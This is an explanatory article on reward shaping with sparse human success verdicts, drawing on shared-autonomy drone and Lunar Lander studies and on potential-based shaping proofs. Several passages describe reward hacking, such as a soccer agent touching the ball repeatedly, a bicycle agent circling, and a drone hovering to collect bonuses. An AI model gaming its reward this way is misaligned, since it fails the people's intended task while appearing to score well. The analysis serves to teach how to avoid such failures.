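# Reward shaping with a sparse human success signal, and how much human feedback it saves

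## Sparse verdicts, dense rewards and the cost of asking a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. The agent receives a number (the reward) after each action and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. For some tasks, a few lines of code can compute the reward. For others, only a person can judge whether an attempt succeeded, and people are slow and cost money. A common compromise is to have code compute a reward at every step for things that usually help, and have a person give one verdict, success or failure, at the end of each attempt. Adding computed terms to the reward so that the agent learns faster is called reward shaping. Shaping often does speed up learning, but it may not reduce the number of times the person has to be asked.

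### A drone, a pad and a camera

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) set up a task that illustrates the whole problem on a small scale. A drone has 30 seconds to land on a square pad with its camera facing one of four objects: a red chair, a gray chair, white styrofoam boards or a door. Only the user knows which object the camera should face.

The state describes the situation to the agent. Here it is ten numbers covering the drone's position, velocity, angle, angular velocity and horizontal offset from the pad. It does not include the target object, but in the experiment a person steers alongside the agent, and the steering commands hint at the target. At each step the agent picks one of 18 actions, each combining a movement (left, right, forward, back, down or hover) with a turn (clockwise, anticlockwise or none). A policy is the rule that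 selects an action in each state. An episode is one flight, from take-off until the drone lands, leaves the permitted area or runs out of time.

The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The difference is small over two steps but grows over longer delays. If the drone acts ten times a second, a success after 12 seconds is worth about 0.30 and one at the 30-second limit about 0.05.

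A Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the drone hovers to the left of the pad, and flights that begin with a move to the right succeed 80 percent of the time, fifty steps later. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor of 0.99, the Q-value of "right" is 0.8 × 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.48. If starting with "left" takes twenty extra steps and changes nothing else, its Q-value is about 0.40. An agent with accurate Q-values can pick the action with the highest one without further planning.

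Accurate Q-values are hard to get. In Q-learning, the method Reddy and colleagues used, the estimate for an action moves towards the reward that followed it plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. A reward at the end of a flight therefore changes the estimate for the last action first, and spreads to earlier actions over many updates. If the agent is rewarded only for success, there is no reward to spread until it has succeeded once.

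### What a reward on success leaves out, and what a reward at every step adds

The simplest reward for the drone is 1 for a successful flight and 0 otherwise. *RDA* (2026), a work on rewards written by language models, uses this kind of reward as its lower baseline on simulated robot tasks. Its stronger baseline is the reward that the benchmarks' developers wrote by hand. In ManiSkill, one of the two benchmarks, that reward typically combines distance-based terms with a bonus for success.

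Researchers call the success-only version sparse and the step-by-step version dense. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines sparsity by the share of possible state transitions whose reward exceeds the base reward, which is usually zero. Rewards are sparse if that share is above zero but far below one, though the definition sets no exact threshold. The paper also argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is. Even with clumsy flying, the drone will earn a sparse reward fairly often if it starts half a metre above the pad, already facing the right object.

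How often the agent succeeds before training starts seems to matter more. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for video-generating models trained on puzzles with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. On mazes, a thousand training steps raised the success rate from 66.1 to 72.9 percent. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, the rate went from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle and favours the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a batch in which every attempt fails. At a success rate of 2.4 percent, about 82 percent of batches of eight independent attempts contain no success. Partial credit for intermediate features of a solution gives the model something to learn from before full solutions become common.

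When an agent can reach its goal without a dense reward, adding one may only speed up learning. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns to bring a crystal into a target orientation. One version received rewards that depended on the direction and size of each move. The other received −1 per step, whatever the move. Both received +100 on reaching the target. Over five training runs, the version with the flat penalty learned more slowly but reached the same final performance. The comparison involved no human judgments, so it is evidence about training time, not human feedback.

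For the drone, the obvious dense reward is a penalty equal to its distance from the pad. This penalty separates good moves from bad ones on the very first flight, long before any success. But *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that distance terms can create artificial local optima, where every small change makes the score worse although a much better solution exists elsewhere. If a wall stands between the drone and the pad, hovering against the wall is a local optimum, because any route around the wall starts by moving away from the pad. The distance term also contains no information about the camera.

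Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly on the given reward while failing at the intended task. It becomes possible wherever a proxy reward, a formula standing in for a person's goal, doesn't match that goal. In Murphy's example, a soccer agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) names reward hacking and inefficient exploration among the risks of badly made dense rewards.

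### Why the distance is easy and the wish is hard

A motion-capture system in the flight room measures the positions of the drone and the pad, so a program can calculate by subtraction whether the drone has moved closer to the pad. Designers routinely base rewards on measured positions. *Learning Agile Tensile Perching for Aerial Robots from Demonstrations* (2025), for example, trains a tethered drone with an approach reward that depends on the drone's position relative to a waypoint near its perch, and a single heat map can show the whole function.

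The verdict "This is what I wanted" is hard to treat the same way, for reasons that differ from task to task. In the drone task, a program could check the camera angle if it knew which object the user had in mind, but only the user knows that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a deeper obstacle, using the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The goal is known, but it is unclear how to write it as a function of a robot's sensors, even though people recognise a clean table when they see one.

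This difference affects how much feedback the agent needs. If only the user knows the goal but can name it, one question ("which object?") could replace hundreds of verdicts. Reddy and colleagues consider a version of their problem in which the agent knows the possible goals and how the user behaves when pursuing each one. The agent can then infer the goal from the user's steering and compute the success reward without any button press. The clean-table task has no such shortcut, so a person has to keep judging whether the table is clean.

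### Adding the two together

Reddy and colleagues write the combined reward as a sum:

R = R_general + R_feedback

The first term, R_general, is known because a program computes it in every state. They describe the second, R_feedback, as "unknown, but observed", meaning that nobody has a formula for it but the agent receives its value when the user responds. In the drone task, R_general penalises distance from the pad, and R_feedback is a large positive number after a success and a large negative one after a crash. Part of this feedback is automated, because motion tracking checks the landing and the experimenter presses a button only to confirm the camera's target.

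A plain sum assumes that a fixed amount of one part makes up for a fixed amount of the other. The drone's task doesn't work this way, because a perfect landing with the camera on the wrong object is a failure. A sum can still work if its weights are right. Suppose the distance penalties come to −40 when the drone flies straight to the pad facing the wrong way, and to −60 when it also takes time to line up the camera. With a success bonus of 10 and no discounting, the careful flight scores −50 and the careless one −40, so the agent learns to ignore the camera. If careful flights always succeed, any bonus above 20 reverses the order. If they succeed half the time, with no extra penalty for failure, the bonus has to exceed 40.

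The sum also assumes that each known term either reflects something the user cares about, such as avoiding crashes, or helps the agent learn without changing which policy is best. Designers can guarantee the second property, under stated conditions, by using potential-based shaping, which gives each state a score and rewards the agent according to changes in that score. A distance penalty chosen because it seemed sensible may change which policy is best.

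The calculation also depends on the person's verdicts being reliable, and mistakes matter more when success is rare. Christiano and colleagues, who asked people to compare pairs of video clips, assumed a 10 percent chance that an answer is random. If the same were true of yes-or-no verdicts, about 5 percent would be wrong, since a random answer is right half the time. In 1,000 flights of which only 20 succeed, the person would correctly approve 19 and wrongly approve 49, so most of the "successes" the agent learns from would be failures. The error rate is probably lower for the drone, as few people would mistake a crash for a landing, but this could be a problem in tasks where failures look like successes.

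In a virtual-reality experiment on how robots should move around people, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) found that feedback participants volunteered captured how safe they felt better than feedback the system prompted them to give. A verdict requested at the end of an episode is prompted feedback, although success at a task may be easier to report on demand than a feeling of safety.

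### Steps, judgements and minutes

Training with a person uses at least three resources. Environment steps are the actions the agent takes, in simulation or in the world. Human judgements are the answers people give. Human minutes are the time people spend giving those answers, including any time spent watching. High interaction efficiency means needing few steps or episodes, and high feedback efficiency means needing few judgements. Authors sometimes present a saving in steps as if it were a saving in feedback.

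An invented example shows how the two can differ. In it, the drone needs 100 verdicts on completed landings to learn where to point its camera, with or without a distance term, because that term contains no information about the camera. Every flight lasts 30 seconds at ten steps a second, and each verdict takes five seconds.

| | Verdict only | Verdict plus distance term |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that end on the pad | 5% | 50% |
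| Flights needed for 100 landings | 2,000 | 200 |
| Environment steps | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Human verdicts | 100 | 100 |
| Human minutes, if the person judges only the landings | about 8 | about 8 |
| Human minutes, if the person watches every flight | 1,000 | 100 |

The distance term cuts the number of steps tenfold but doesn't reduce the number of verdicts the person has to give. It saves them time only if they would otherwise have to watch the flights that miss the pad. The choice of baseline can make shaping appear to save verdicts. A researcher who asked for a verdict after every flight would report a fall from 2,000 verdicts to 200. But the motion tracker can already score every flight that misses the pad as a failure, so a program that asks only about the other flights needs just 100 verdicts without any shaping.

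In real studies too, the number of judgements doesn't rise in proportion to the time people spend. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work had, for less than ten times the human time. Their clips lasted one or two seconds and people took three to five seconds on average to compare them, whereas the earlier studies had asked people to compare whole attempts. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose the better of two long answers from a language model and 455 seconds when they also marked passages within them. The extra 36 seconds raised the yield from one training pair to about ten. Most of those pairs were synthetic, built from the passages that annotators disliked, so the count alone doesn't show how much more the model can learn from them.

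*Beyond Labels* (2026) defines the cost of a question as the number of seconds a person is expected to need to answer it. In its crowdsourced measurements, this time rose with the number of items in a question, and it rose faster when people had to rank the whole set than when they picked out one item. Few robotics studies report this kind of measurement. Of the twenty that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, eight report the number of data points people supplied, five measure cognitive load, two check whether the feedback was correct and one examines its timing.

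More computation can reduce the number of human judgements needed. On one maze task, the method in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) reached 90 percent of the return available with full feedback. It used about thirty times fewer reward labels than simple non-adaptive selection, but about twenty times more computation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what labelling and computing cost. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari game cost about $25, and five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage about $36.

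## Training with known terms and one verdict per attempt

The drone experiment comes from an early attempt to train an agent on computed terms and a person's verdicts together. Reddy and colleagues were studying shared autonomy, in which a person (the pilot) and an agent (the copilot) steer the same vehicle. The pilot knows the goal but flies badly. The copilot can learn to fly well, but its sensors don't reveal the goal. It trains on the sum from the previous section:

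R = R_general + R_feedback

Reddy and colleagues expected two benefits from splitting the reward this way. R_general gives the agent something to learn from at every step, so the agent should need fewer flights with a person. A program can also compute R_general with nobody present, so the agent can practise before the person arrives.

### Three assumptions about the pilot

How much human effort R_feedback takes depends on what the designer knows about the pilot. Reddy and colleagues consider three cases.

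The most favourable case, described in the previous section, needs no verdicts because the designer has a list of possible goals and a model of how the pilot steers towards each one. The only unknown in R_feedback is then the goal, and the reward is high when the vehicle reaches it and 0 otherwise. The agent estimates the goal by Bayesian inference, which raises the probability of goals that would explain the pilot's steering. Suppose two landing sites are equally likely, and the pilot presses "left" 80 percent of the time when heading for the left site and 30 percent of the time when heading for the right one. After one press of "left", the probability of the left site is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 percent. After a second press, it is about 88 percent.

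If the designer has the list of goals but no model of the pilot, R_feedback keeps the same form, but the agent has to learn to predict the goal from the steering. Reddy and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to do this using data from the pilot. This requires example flights but no verdicts.

If the designer has neither, someone has to supply the value of R_feedback, typically once per flight. The pilot's key presses become part of the agent's input, and the agent has to learn how they relate to the goal. Most of the experiments use this case because it allows for goals that nobody could list in advance.

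In simulation, agents that inferred the pilot's goal outperformed agents that received only the raw key presses, and the version with a model of the pilot did best. That model was roughly correct for the simulated pilot but may be less accurate for a real person. Newer systems still infer goals. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes ARAS, an assistant for people who can give only a few simple commands. ARAS estimates the goal from those commands and images from an overhead camera. The success rate rose from 86 percent under manual control to 92.8 percent with ARAS.

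### The training loop

When the agent knows neither the goals nor the pilot's habits, each flight goes like this:

1. The agent combines the state and the pilot's current key press into one input.
2. It chooses an action, and the vehicle carries it out.
3. It stores the input, the action, the reward and the next input in memory. Until the flight ends, the reward contains only the known terms.
4. When the flight ends, the verdict arrives and becomes part of the reward for the last step.
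5. Before the next flight, the agent draws random batches from memory and applies the Q-learning update to them.

Deep Q-learning usually updates the network after every step. Reddy and colleagues updated it between flights instead, because the computation could make the controls lag while someone was steering. Storing past flights also lets the agent reuse them, so one verdict can contribute to many updates.

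The copilot doesn't simply take the action with the highest Q-value. People steer by watching what their commands do, and their steering gets worse if the vehicle keeps ignoring them. The copilot therefore looks for actions that are good enough and takes the one most similar to the pilot's. An action a is good enough if

Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α)(Q_max − Q_min)

where Q_max and Q_min are the highest and lowest Q-values available in that situation, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose "right" has a Q-value of 0.48, "hover" 0.40 and "left" 0.08. With α = 0.6, an action needs to be at least 0.16 above the lowest value. "Hover" passes, so a pilot who presses it gets it. "Left" fails, and the copilot substitutes something else. At α = 0 only the best action passes, and the copilot is in full control. At α = 1 every action passes, and the vehicle does whatever the pilot asks.

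In both studies with people, the copilot trained in simulation without a pilot before anyone flew with it. For the drone, the simulator treated the vehicle as a single point with perfect sensors and chose a camera angle at random for each flight, in place of a person's choice of object. Training then continued from the same network weights on data from the real pilot, a stage called fine-tuning.

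### Lunar Lander and the drone

Most of the evidence comes from Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a vehicle between two flags. The flags' position changes from game to game and is not part of the copilot's state. R_general penalises speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the pilot wants to land. R_feedback is a large positive number for landing at the right site and a large negative one for crashing or leaving the area.

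Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots. The slow pilot is a well-trained policy that repeats its previous action 85 percent of the time, like a person with poor reactions. The noisy pilot is a similar policy that acts at random 30 percent of the time. The signalling pilot uses the side thruster to move towards the landing site but never fires the main engine, so it can't land alone.

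| Simulated pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15.0% | 28.7% | 75.0% | 18.6% | 236 |
| Noisy | 15.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% | 604 |
| Signalling | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 800 |
| None (copilot by itself) | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% | 742 |

The copilot was much better at preventing crashes than at producing successes. With the slow pilot, crashes fell by 56 per hundred flights while successes rose by 14, so most of the flights that no longer crashed still failed. Staying upright and slow doesn't require knowing where to land, which may explain the difference. In the last row of the table, a copilot with no pilot rarely crashes but hardly ever finds the site. The speed and tilt penalties may be responsible for the low crash rate, but R_feedback also punishes crashes, and the table doesn't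 show their effects separately.

The slow pilot's copilot used 236 verdicts, one per episode. None had to come from a person, because the game places the flags and can check the landing automatically.

The study with real players had 12 participants, who each played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot. The standard game was too hard for them, so Reddy and colleagues made the vehicle's legs tougher. Every participant succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. The teams both succeeded and crashed more often than the copilot alone. Players found that the copilot helped them avoid crashes, but that it was somewhat inconsistent and slowed the descent by stabilising the vehicle too much.

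In the drone study, four people each flew 20 times in each condition. The known term was the distance penalty, and the experimenter pressed the button. If fine-tuning used only the assisted flights, it involved at most 20 button presses per pilot. Success rates again rose significantly and crash rates fell, but Reddy and colleagues call this evidence "mainly anecdotal" because the group was small.

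### What caused the improvement

These experiments show that a copilot helps, but not that R_general reduced the number of verdicts it needed, because the main text reports no run without the known terms. Reddy and colleagues argue that R_general saves feedback, which is a reasonable expectation, but they don't measure the saving. A direct test would compare training runs that differ only in whether they include R_general.

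Pretraining is another possible cause. Reddy and colleagues trained Lunar Lander copilots with one simulated pilot and tested them with others. The slow pilot succeeded in 29 of 100 test games with a copilot that had trained without any pilot, and in 31 of 100 with one that had trained with the slow pilot. Reddy and colleagues suggest that pretraining could therefore save people time. But the noisy pilot succeeded only 4 percent of the time with the copilot that had trained alone, compared with 21 percent with one that had trained with the noisy pilot. So training without a pilot seems to be enough for only some kinds of bad flying.

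The rule for sharing control in the drone study also matters. Reddy and colleagues set α to 1 while the pilot was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise, so under the formula above, the drone did exactly what the pilot pressed, and the copilot took over only when the pilot let go. Pilots tended to turn the drone towards the object first and then leave the flying to the copilot. Such a copilot can help a great deal without learning anything about the camera, since the person handles that part. It mainly needs to reach the pad, which the distance penalty and the simulator could have taught it without any verdicts. My reading would be wrong if fine-tuning substantially changed how the copilot flew, but there is no way to tell because the study didn't include a copilot frozen after pretraining.

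### Later interfaces and what they asked of people

Several members of the same group later built interfaces that learn from sparse feedback, mostly for people who can't use a keyboard or joystick. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) presents a typing interface for users who select words by looking at them. *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of gaze signal to control a simulated robot arm that flips switches and reaches for bottles. *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) introduces ORBIT, which lets people steer through simulated rooms by gaze. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, uses the two-part reward again for a real robot arm that threads nuts, meshes gears and inserts pegs.

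The table gives the human signals each interface used in its main study. The minutes are the number of signals times the average length of an attempt, except for the robot arm, where they are the length of the recordings.

| Interface | Signals from each person | Human minutes | What the agent started with |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2T (Gao and colleagues) | 250 selections kept or deleted with the old interface, then 250 with X2T | about 33 | A calibrated gaze tracker |
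| ASHA (Chen and colleagues) | Up to 50 success-or-failure verdicts per condition | about 11 | Robot skills learned in simulation, plus gaze recordings from 6 or 8 videos |
| ORBIT (Gao and colleagues) | 200 success-or-failure verdicts | about 60 | 1,200 labelled episodes from one expert user |
| Robot-arm copilot (Sha and colleagues) | No verdicts | under 5, for recordings of an operator | A simulator matched to the real arm |

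The counts aren't directly comparable, because a signal in one row can carry much more information than a signal in another. In X2T, each verdict concerns a single choice among eight words. The reward is 0 if the user deletes the word and 1 otherwise. There is no long sequence of actions to assign credit across, so a dense term would add little. Users would delete a wrong word anyway, so giving the feedback takes almost no extra effort.

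X2T gets its prior knowledge from the old gaze interface. It multiplies the old interface's probability for each word by its own predicted probability that the user will keep that word. If the old interface gives "cat" 40 percent and "car" 60 percent, but X2T predicts that the user would keep "cat" 90 percent of the time and "car" 30 percent, the products are 0.36 and 0.18, so X2T picks "cat". Ten of the 12 participants typed more accurately with X2T than with the old interface.

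X2T also tolerates wrong feedback well. Participants deleted mistakes and kept correct words in 98.6 percent of interactions. When Gao and colleagues flipped the recorded rewards at random, X2T outperformed the old interface across a wide range of error rates and did worse only when half the rewards were wrong and so carried no information. Errors did much less harm here than in the previous section's example of rare drone landings, where a 5 percent error rate made most of the "successes" false. Correct selections are common in typing, so false approvals don't outnumber the real ones.

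ASHA addresses a harder problem, because the person judges a whole attempt with one button press. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using dense rewards only in simulation, before the person takes part. There, the arm practises with a reward that rises as its hand approaches the right switch, or with partial credit for opening a door and reaching a bottle. Once the person takes part, their verdict is the only reward, and the agent has to learn to tell from their gaze which practised skill they want.

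The agent then learns far more than one bit from each success. Suppose the user wants the third switch, and the arm hits the wrong one twice before getting it right. The success shows that the third switch was the target, so the pretrained policy can compute what the arm should have done at every step of all three attempts, and the interface trains on those corrected actions. This relies on the user repeating the same task until it works. After five failures in a row, the experimenters moved the user on to another task, and the agent learned nothing from those attempts. That happened in 20 percent of the switch tasks and 6 percent of the bottle tasks.

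Chen and colleagues tested the parts of ASHA separately, using simulated gaze. The full method reached 83 percent success on switches and 79 percent on bottles. Without relabelling the failures, it reached 54 and 55 percent. A standard algorithm trained from scratch never succeeded at either task. In the study with people, after about 20 episodes, ASHA overtook a version that didn't learn from feedback.

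Those 20 episodes came after extensive pretraining on practice tasks. For the switch task, pretraining took a million environment steps, whereas 50 episodes with a person contain at most 10,000. Chen and colleagues used simulator time to reduce human time, which is worthwhile when a simulator is available and someone can write rewards for the practice tasks. The human effort was also slightly lower than the episode count suggests, because a program labelled every time-out as a failure.

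ORBIT has no dense terms at any stage. Every attempt earns 1 or 0 at the end, and the agent learns first from a stock of old attempts and then from new ones. With simulated commands, Gao and colleagues varied the size of the stock:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 old attempts | 95.2% |
| 500 old attempts | 89.5% |
| 100 old attempts | 69.3% |
| 500 new attempts, no old ones | 17.9% |
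| The existing interface, for comparison | 79.9% |

Starting with a stock of 100 attempts produced an interface worse than the one people already had. Starting with no stock was worse still, even with 500 attempts of live training. Pretraining can therefore make a large difference without R_general, which makes it a more plausible explanation for some of the gains in 2018.

The two kinds of pretraining need different amounts of human feedback, though. Reddy and colleagues' simulator needed no human verdicts, while ORBIT's old attempts all had success labels. In the user study, ORBIT's first author had supplied the 1,200 old attempts, which would take about six hours at the participants' pace. That adds 100 labelled attempts per participant to the 200 that each of the 12 made. The saving grows if more people reuse the old attempts, but it also depends on how similar those people are to the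 person who supplied them. Participants needed about 100 attempts before ORBIT beat the existing interface, whereas the first author needed fewer than 20 with ORBIT trained on his own data.

Sha and colleagues removed human verdicts. Their reward is R_general + R_success, where R_general contains the known terms, which reward alignment and an upright grip and penalise hard contact. The simulator can supply R_success, because a program can check whether a peg has reached the bottom of its hole. The person only has to steer, and during training a stand-in does this instead. It looks up the recorded commands most similar to its current one and replays a short stretch that followed one of them. When 12 novices and 4 experienced operators used the trained copilot on the real arm, it generally raised success rates and shortened completion times.

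A stand-in built from recordings doesn't capture how people change their behaviour once they have help. Gao and colleagues found that X2T did worse when trained and tested on gaze data that participants had produced for the old interface than on data they had produced while using X2T. The participants had apparently learned to look at the screen in ways that suited the new system. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in assumes people behave the same way with and without assistance.

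How well the copilot learned also depended on the simulated operator it trained with. Sha and colleagues trained a second copilot with the same reward but a different simulated operator, a neural network that imitated the recordings. They scored performance from 0 to 1 by how far the task progressed. The second copilot lowered its operator's score on peg insertion from 0.71 to 0.40, while the copilot trained with the look-up operator raised its operator's score from 0.85 to 0.99. Sha and colleagues suggest that the weaker copilot settled into a local optimum "where only generalized rewards are obtained". There, it could hold the peg upright and avoid hard contact without ever inserting it.

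## Writing automatic terms that do not change the task

Before training, a designer can guard against results like that of Sha and colleagues' weaker copilot by deciding which automatic terms are part of the goal and which are only hints that guide the agent toward it. One way to tell is to imagine an otherwise successful attempt that scores badly on the term. If the person would object to it, the term is part of the goal; otherwise, the term is a hint.

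A pilot would object to a drone that reached the right pad with a broken rotor, so a penalty for hard impacts is part of the goal. It can stay an ordinary reward term, weighted by how much the pilot minds them. A term based on distance from the pad is a hint, because nobody minds if the drone moves away from the pad for a few seconds to fly around a wall.

Some hints look like goals, such as Lunar Lander's penalties on speed and tilt. Most players want to avoid crashing, not to descend slowly, and some found the copilot's descent too slow. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that should walk fast. A reward for walking like a person might keep the robot from discovering a faster gait that looks nothing like a person's.

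### Paying for changes in a score

The agent adds up all its rewards and can't tell a hint from a goal, so a hint needs a form that leaves the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell found such a form in 1999. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, sets it out, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

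F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The action a appears on the left only because rewards can depend on it. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the pad in metres and there is no discounting. Moving from 5 metres to 4 earns a reward of 1, and moving back earns −1.

The proof consists of adding up these extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, with the usual discounting:

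(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). They cancel. The same happens to every potential between the start and the end, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return drops by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

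This argument holds even if the potentials are poorly chosen. A designer could give the highest potentials to the worst states, and the best policy would still have the highest return.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions or gives rewards, no other term that depends only on the state, the action and the next state is sure to preserve the best policies. In a review of the theory, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that people sometimes overstate this result, since other forms can be safe for a particular environment or under extra assumptions.

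### A bicycle that circles and a drone that hovers

The best-known example of a shaping reward that changed the task comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it was rewarded on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not punished on the rest.

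Klassen gives a small numerical example. Four positions lie in a row, and moving from the last one to the goal gives a reward of 100. Every other move gives −1, and rewards are not discounted. The designer then adds 3 to the reward for each move towards the goal. A step forward and back now gives 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent with unlimited time can collect more reward by repeating these two moves than by reaching the goal.

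A potential removes the profit from the round trip. If the four positions have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal has a potential of 0, a forward move between positions still earns 2, but a backward move now loses 4. The round trip therefore loses 2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

In the other common failure, the drone stays still. Suppose the designer wants it to steady itself above the pad before landing, and gives a reward of 0.1 for each step it hovers there, for up to 100 steps. A drone that hovers the whole time collects 10. One that lands at step 20 ends the episode with 2 from hovering, plus the success bonus. Without discounting, the bonus has to exceed 8 for landing to be the better choice. If the pilot marks only half of all landings as successes, it has to exceed 16. Discounting lowers the threshold a little, because most of the hovering reward arrives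 late. With γ = 0.99 and landings that always succeed, it falls from 8 to about 5.5.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, warns that bonuses given at every step can encourage an agent to prolong episodes. Giving a bonus only once stops it from accumulating but doesn't make it safe. For example, a single bonus of 3 for passing a waypoint makes a detour worthwhile even if the detour reduces the rest of the reward by 2 and has no other use.

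*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares rewarding the agent with Φ at each step to rewarding it for an improvement in Φ. In the hovering example, the designer can set Φ to 1 in states above the pad and 0 in all others, including the starting position and the landed state. Without discounting, the drone then receives 1 when it arrives above the pad, 0 while it stays there, and −1 when it lands.

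| Hint | Hovers for 100 steps | Lands at step 20 | Success bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per step of hovering | 10 | 2 + bonus | 8 |
| Potential, set to zero when time runs out | 0 | bonus | 0 |
| Potential, not set to zero when time runs out | 1 | bonus | 1 |

The last row shows the effect of a small mistake, computing the potential as usual when time runs out. The hovering drone then keeps the 1 it received on arrival, while the landing drone loses it.

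### Endings, time-outs and the discount factor

The proof holds only if the potential at the end of an episode is zero, or at least the same however the episode ends. According to Bahrpeyma, Grzes (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can converge to a different solution if the designer ignores this condition. The condition applies to every true ending, so a crash and a landing both get a potential of zero. A potential from a neural network won't be zero at the end of an episode unless the program sets it to zero.

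The right potential for a time-out depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. For Reddy and colleagues' drone, running out of time is a failure, so the time-out is a true ending and its potential should be zero. The agent's state should also include the remaining time, since otherwise the agent can't anticipate the loss. In other tasks, the time limit exists only so that training can restart. The last state is then an ordinary state, and the learner should add its estimate of the return that would have followed. Shaping lowers that estimate by Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover potential.

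A mistake here matters more in shorter episodes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate that with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover is at most about 4 percent of the largest potential. With a limit of 100 steps, it would be up to 37 percent.

The shaping reward also has to use the same discount factor as the learner. Leaving γ out and using the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the protected form at every step. If γ is 0.99 and hovering has a potential of 10, the extra reward is 0.1 per step, which brings back the hovering bonus.

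The potential may use information that the agent doesn't have. The cancellation works for every path through the states, so it also holds for agents that see only part of their surroundings, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out. For example, a designer could use a full map of the room to compute the drone's distance during training, even if the drone flies by camera.

### A potential works like a starting guess

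Wiewiora proved that, in Q-learning with a table of values, adding a potential-based shaping reward when all Q-values start at zero has the same effect as leaving out that reward and starting the Q-values at Φ(s) for every action in each state s.

Suppose a move takes the agent from a state with a potential of 0.4 to one with a potential of 0.5, with no other reward and γ = 0.99. The learner that receives shaping gets a reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.095. Its Q-values for both states are still zero, so its estimate was 0.095 too low. The other learner's old estimate was 0.4, and the discounted value of the next state is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so its estimate was also 0.095 too low. If both learn from the same experiences, the two errors stay equal at every update, and their Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s).

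That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value. The two learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all common methods do. The proof covers tables, not neural networks. A designer using a table can skip shaping and set the starting values directly. This is harder with a neural network, which is one reason to use shaping rewards instead.

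Because of this equivalence, a distance potential gives the drone an initial guess that being near the pad is good, but no guess about the camera. If the guess is wrong, the drone has to unlearn it from real rewards, some of which are human verdicts in this setting.

The best possible guess is the true value of each state, meaning the return that the best policy would get from there, though anyone who knows these values has already solved the task. Klassen notes that using them as potentials makes the best achievable return after shaping zero from every state. If actions have predictable results, the best action in each state earns exactly zero and every other action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead.

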